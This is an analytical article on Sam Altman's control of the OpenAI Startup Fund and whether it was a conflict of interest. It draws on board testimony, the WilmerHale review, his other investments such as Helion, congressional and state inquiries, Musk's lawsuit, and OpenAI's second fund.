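Toner is the only one of the four clearly on record about the fund. The others have spoken mostly about Altman's honesty in general, so it would be a mistake to read their testimony as about the fund.

Sutskever opened his 52-page memo for the outside directors by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern" of lying. Sutskever said in his deposition that either D'Angelo or the three outside directors together had asked him for supporting screenshots. Published descriptions of the memo focus on how Altman dealt with executives and what he told people about safety procedures.

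The jury also heard McCauley's testimony, Fortune (2026) reported, but the published accounts of it contain nothing about the fund. D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat, has said the least in public. On the day of the firing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked him whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo answered "No", according to The New York Times. The directors knew by then who owned the fund, so D'Angelo, who voted against Altman, apparently did not see the ownership as evidence of corruption.

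### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an outside investigation a condition of leaving. They wanted it to cover, among other things, the allegation that Altman had concealed his financial entanglements, which could easily include the fund. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale and published a summary of the firm's conclusions on March 8, 2024, when Altman was still the fund's legal owner.

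WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. It concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's "conduct did not mandate removal", Gerut (2024) reported for Fortune. The firm also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

The summary does not mention the Startup Fund. It rules out several causes for the firing, including worries about product safety, OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors. A chief executive's silence about owning a fund is not clearly any of these, but it could easily contribute to a loss of trust. The summary therefore neither supports nor contradicts Toner's account of the fund. The phrase "did not mandate removal" means that the board was free to keep Altman, not that he had been candid.

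A full report might have settled the matter, but none appears to exist. The journalist Ronan Farrow said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and that the public got a press release of about 800 words. The firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced reports hundreds of pages long. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the episode was the failure to tell the public what had really happened.

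### How OpenAI and Altman have replied

Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the firing, and Lawrence Summers, another new director, answered Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that they regretted that she had returned to issues WilmerHale's review had "thoroughly examined", and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

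Taylor and Summers based their praise of Altman on their time on the board, which began in November 2023. They had no direct knowledge of what he told the previous board between 2021 and the summer of 2023. He may also have become more open because he had been fired. The published conclusions of WilmerHale's review don't mention the fund, so readers cannot tell how thoroughly the firm examined it.

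Altman's answers have mostly been about money. He told the old board that he did not benefit from the fund, and he testified in 2026 that he had never received any money from it. He also said of his dealings with the directors who fired him, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings", which is a statement of regret but not an admission that he withheld anything.

Musk's lawyers focused their cross-examination of Altman on his honesty. They cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner and asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

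Altman testified about the fund earlier, under questioning by his own side. Lopatto and Field's notes on the cross-examination describe more than ten minutes of questions about people who had called him a liar, but they record no question about why he hadn't told the board that he owned the fund.

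## Why did control pass to Ian Hathaway, and was Altman's ownership a conflict of interest?

Altman gave up control of the fund in March 2024, six weeks after Axios reported that he owned it. OpenAI said it had always meant his ownership to be temporary. The arrangement was a conflict of interest even if Altman earned nothing from it, because he had duties to both OpenAI and the fund's outside investors. No evidence has surfaced that he abused the position. The official inquiries that began in 2026 concern companies in which Altman owns shares and stands to gain, not his ownership of the fund.

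### The handover

On February 15, 2024, Axios reported, citing federal securities filings, that Altman was the fund's legal owner. OpenAI told Axios that it had wanted to start quickly, that it might need to "re-examine our governance structure" before it changed the fund, and that its priority was to establish a new board. OpenAI had had a temporary board of three since Altman returned in November. On March 8, it added three directors and gave Altman back his seat.

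The change to the fund appeared three weeks later, in an SEC filing dated March 29. Axios reported it on April 1, and Reuters then reported that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. The filing date falls at the annual deadline for Form ADV, so Hathaway may have taken over a little earlier.

Hathaway was the obvious successor. He had been a partner since 2021 and had led the investments in Harvey and Speak, according to Quartz. The Decoder also lists Cursor among his investments and reports that he co-managed the fund from the start. In late April, the Voicebot article *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* (2024) called him the fund's manager and only partner.

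Hathaway took legal control of the fund's general partner from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The limited partners kept their stakes and the fund kept its companies. OpenAI itself did not gain control of the fund, and neither OpenAI nor Hathaway has said whether OpenAI's board can replace him. Hathaway still has less of a conflict of interest than Altman had, because he doesn't run the company whose models the startups want.

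### How temporary was it?

OpenAI's reason fits the launch well, since naming one person was quicker than deciding which part of OpenAI should own the general partner. But haste explains a few months of ownership at most, and Altman kept the fund for two years and eight months. When the fund amended its Form D in May 2023, it could have named someone else but listed Altman.

The delay is harder to explain because Hathaway, a suitable successor, had worked at the fund from the beginning. Altman's tax explanation, which depended on his having no OpenAI equity, doesn't account for the delay. Hathaway could have taken the position in 2021 if he had no equity either, and if he did have equity, someone had found a way around the tax problem by 2024. OpenAI has not said whether Hathaway had equity.

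Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that the arrangement was temporary. Hathaway signed for the first special purpose vehicle two weeks before the Axios report, so the change had begun before the press coverage. OpenAI also had a sensible reason to wait for a full board after Altman's firing. By the end of 2023, OpenAI probably did intend to replace Altman, and the publicity sped up the change. For the two years before that, nothing public shows a plan or a deadline, so the arrangement seems to have been temporary only in the sense that nobody meant it to be permanent.

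### The case that it was a conflict

A person has a conflict of interest when they must act for one party but have another duty or interest that could affect their judgment. The conflict can exist even if they don't profit or do anything wrong.

A person who controls a general partner normally has a duty to seek a good return for the limited partners, though the partnership agreement can narrow that duty. As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman also had a duty to a nonprofit that put its mission ahead of anyone's returns.

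These duties could conflict even in a routine decision, such as which startup gets early access to a model. Two startups might want access when OpenAI has the staff to support only one. If the fund owned shares in the smaller startup but the larger would be a better customer for OpenAI, Altman would be acting for both the fund's limited partners, who would want him to choose the smaller, and OpenAI, which would want the larger.

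Microsoft had invested in the fund and was also OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud supplier, so Altman managed Microsoft's money while bargaining with Microsoft on OpenAI's behalf. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the unnamed limited partners also wanted something from OpenAI, such as a place in its next funding round.

The board's lack of ownership rights in the fund was a more basic problem. A board that fires a chief executive expects to recover whatever that person held on the organisation's behalf, but Altman kept the fund during his five days out of the job.

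### The case that it was not

The best argument in Altman's favour is that, by his and OpenAI's account, he made no money from the fund and had no right to any. If so, he lacked the usual motive for misusing such a position. OpenAI's interests and the fund's also usually coincided, because a startup that grew by using OpenAI's models became a bigger customer.

Altman's name was also in public filings, so he did not hide his ownership from regulators. This is a weaker defence, because filing a form with the SEC is no substitute for telling the board.

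OpenAI also deserves some credit for transferring the fund, which ended Altman's double role. But the transfer doesn't settle whether that role was acceptable while it lasted, and it came only after most of the directors who had asked about the fund had left.

### Conflicts that don't depend on profit

Running the fund gave Altman influence even without a share of the returns. Founders had a reason to stay on good terms with him, and so did investors who wanted to join the same funding rounds. This goodwill was more useful to Altman than to most executives because he also invested in startups for himself.

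Altman's own investing created a less obvious problem. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) reported that he had raised outside money that year for a new venture fund of his own. When a promising founder approached him, he could in principle steer the deal to the OpenAI fund, to his own fund, or to both. He had no share of the OpenAI fund's profits, so he had a possible reason to send the best deals to his own fund. Venture firms pay their managers carried interest partly to prevent this.

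Altman could also have used the fund to do favours, for example by backing a customer or supplier of a company he owned. No such case is publicly known. No founder is known to have accused him of trading the fund's money for something else, and no limited partner is known to have accused him of neglecting its interests. Such evidence would mostly be in private emails and agreements, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring. But journalists and Musk's lawyers have examined Altman's dealings for years, and they have found much more to question in his personal investments than in the fund.

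### Helion and Altman's other investments

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI. A company spokesperson later told Fortune (2024) that he also held no profit participation units, the equity-like pay that some employees receive. The testimony was accurate about direct equity, though Altman has since confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator. It also left out his stakes in other companies. Wallstreetcn's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, puts his 2024 salary at $66,000 and traces his wealth mainly to stakes in hundreds of startups.

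Helion, a nuclear fusion company, is the clearest example of how OpenAI's decisions can affect Altman's wealth. Altman has owned shares in it since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021, his largest personal investment. According to the Journal, he later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. The deal would have raised the value of existing shares by a similar multiple on paper, and Altman would have been one of the main beneficiaries.

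OpenAI rejected the proposal, but the two companies agreed that OpenAI could buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity before 2035. Wallstreetcn reports that Helion has used this contract in talks with investors to support its valuation. OpenAI can therefore make Altman's shares in Helion more valuable by becoming a customer. After the agreement, Helion sought $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital, which is also a major investor in OpenAI. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026.

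Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. Altman also recused himself from recent talks between OpenAI and Helion, according to *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, Infinity Compliance's repost of another Journal article. The refusal to invest suggests that the company's checks worked on that occasion. However, recusal has limits when everyone left to make the decision works for the person who recused himself. Some employees avoided a Slack channel about the Helion investment because they feared a court might one day read their messages.

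Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which Altman's family fund owns shares, is a closer parallel to the Startup Fund. The Journal reported that in 2025 Altman discussed a partnership with Stoke Space and the possibility of OpenAI taking control of it, and that some OpenAI directors did not know about the talks. In both cases, people who were supposed to supervise Altman lacked the information to do it.

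In January 2026, OpenAI also invested its own money in Merge Labs, a brain-implant startup that Altman co-founded. Founders usually own a large stake, which would put him on both sides of that deal. His backing does not guarantee that a startup will get OpenAI's money, though. Palazzolo wrote in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* that Helion and the chip maker Cerebras had benefited from doing business with OpenAI, while Rain AI, another chip startup Altman had backed, sold patents to OpenAI after an acquisition fell through.

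Helion is a more serious conflict of interest than the fund because Altman could gain enormous sums from it. His main failing with the fund was not telling the outside directors that he owned it, when they could easily have ended the arrangement.

### The official inquiries

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, as part of an investigation into conflicts of interest where nonprofit money goes into startups. Its Republican chairman, James Comer, cited the Helion proposal and the disclosure that Greg Brockman owns part of Altman's family fund. He asked Altman to provide, by May 22, a briefing on the audit committee that OpenAI's new board had set up to review conflicts, and all of the company's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015.

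Comer's letter does not mention the Startup Fund, but some of the documents he requested could show which rules applied to Altman when he took control of the fund in 2021. The letter was a request rather than a subpoena, and OpenAI is not known to have released any of the documents.

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's stock-market filings closely. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported that their legal interest is in state pension funds, which they said would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares. Pension funds often hold index funds, which have to buy a company's shares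 once it joins the index.

The attorneys general also objected to Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI, which he has often presented as a sign that he isn't motivated by money. They argued that without equity, his finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance, since he can do well when OpenAI does badly.

Neither West Virginia's announcement nor the detailed list of requests in Columbia Gorge News mentions the Startup Fund. The attorneys general want OpenAI to disclose Altman's personal investments in its business partners, any deals he proposed with them, and how the board reviewed those deals. They also want the board's specific findings about his candor in November 2023. OpenAI would probably have to include the fund to answer that last request honestly.

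Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and both letters, which relied on the Journal's reporting, came while Musk's case against OpenAI was in court. These circumstances are a reason to treat the accusations with some caution, but they don't affect the Helion figures, which came from the Journal.

### Musk's claims against the fund

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and many OpenAI companies in August 2024. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) argues that Altman built an "opaque web" of for-profit affiliates to drain the nonprofit of its technology and staff. His lawyers named eleven entities of the fund family as defendants because they considered them part of this web. Musk wanted the court to make the defendants give up their gains, which a court can generally order only against parties to the case.

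The complaint gives these entities' formation dates and addresses but contains little about what most of them did. It uses "OpenAI" for the nonprofit and every company in the case, so it is difficult to separate an accusation against the fund from one against OpenAI as a whole. The most specific allegation, which OpenAI later denied, was that Altman controlled the main fund and stood to profit from it.

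Musk and Zilis's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) increased the number of claims from 15 to 26, and Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) reduced it to 21. The fund's entities remained defendants throughout, and OpenAI was still filing papers on their behalf in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Later that month, Musk dropped his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had misused assets given for a charitable purpose.

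On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had filed his claims against OpenAI after the legal deadline. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was free to reject the verdict, accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki. The court therefore never ruled on whether Altman's control of the fund was proper or whether he stood to profit from it.

### The second fund

In August 2026, news emerged of a second, $400 million OpenAI fund. Everything Startups lists OpenAI as its only investor, and The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reported on September 2 that all the money comes from OpenAI's balance sheet. This may be a change of plan, because Kate Clark wrote in an earlier column for The Information that OpenAI's representatives had told venture capitalists they would soon start raising a much larger second fund, which suggests they then expected to use outside money.

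OpenAI has been looking for an experienced venture capitalist to run the new fund, but no name has emerged. Hathaway's role in it, if any, is also unclear. Clark thought OpenAI would struggle to hire from a leading firm, because partners there don't like to leave before their funds have paid out. She expected Altman to choose someone he already knew, from Y Combinator or from the independent investors he had done deals with. Such a person might find it hard to refuse him.

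Using only OpenAI's money removes some of the objections to the first fund. There are no outside limited partners, so the manager has no separate duty to Microsoft or to investors whose names are secret. The gains should go to OpenAI, as many people wrongly assumed they did with the first fund.

Being the sole investor does not guarantee that OpenAI's board controls the later fund. Altman controlled the first fund without investing in it, and a sole investor could in theory also leave control to someone else. OpenAI would almost certainly insist on owning the general partner this time, or at least on a right to replace it, but no published account of the fund confirms this.

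Other objections to the fund remain whoever owns it. OpenAI will still be favouring some companies that buy its models over others, and it may end up competing with them, as it did with Cursor. Altman's personal investments could also cause more problems than before. If the second fund backed one of his companies, it would be using OpenAI's money, whereas the first would have used outside investors' money. The use of OpenAI's money is what made the Helion proposal so contentious. A rule against investing in companies that Altman owns would solve this problem, but OpenAI has not announced one.

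OpenAI's stock-market filing might eventually resolve some of these questions. The company submitted it confidentially on June 8, 2026, so the SEC could read it but investors could not (The Next Web, 2026). At the end of October, OpenAI was still raising money privately, with a reduced target of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing shares to investors. The filing must describe deals from about the past three years that were worth more than $120,000 and were either between the company and its executives or ones in which they had a material interest. For a filing made in 2026, that period includes Altman's last 15 months in control of the first fund. But OpenAI could argue that he had no material interest in the fund and leave it out. The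 filing might not mention the second fund separately either, since $400 million is less than 0.1% of the roughly $850 billion at which investors valued OpenAI that spring.
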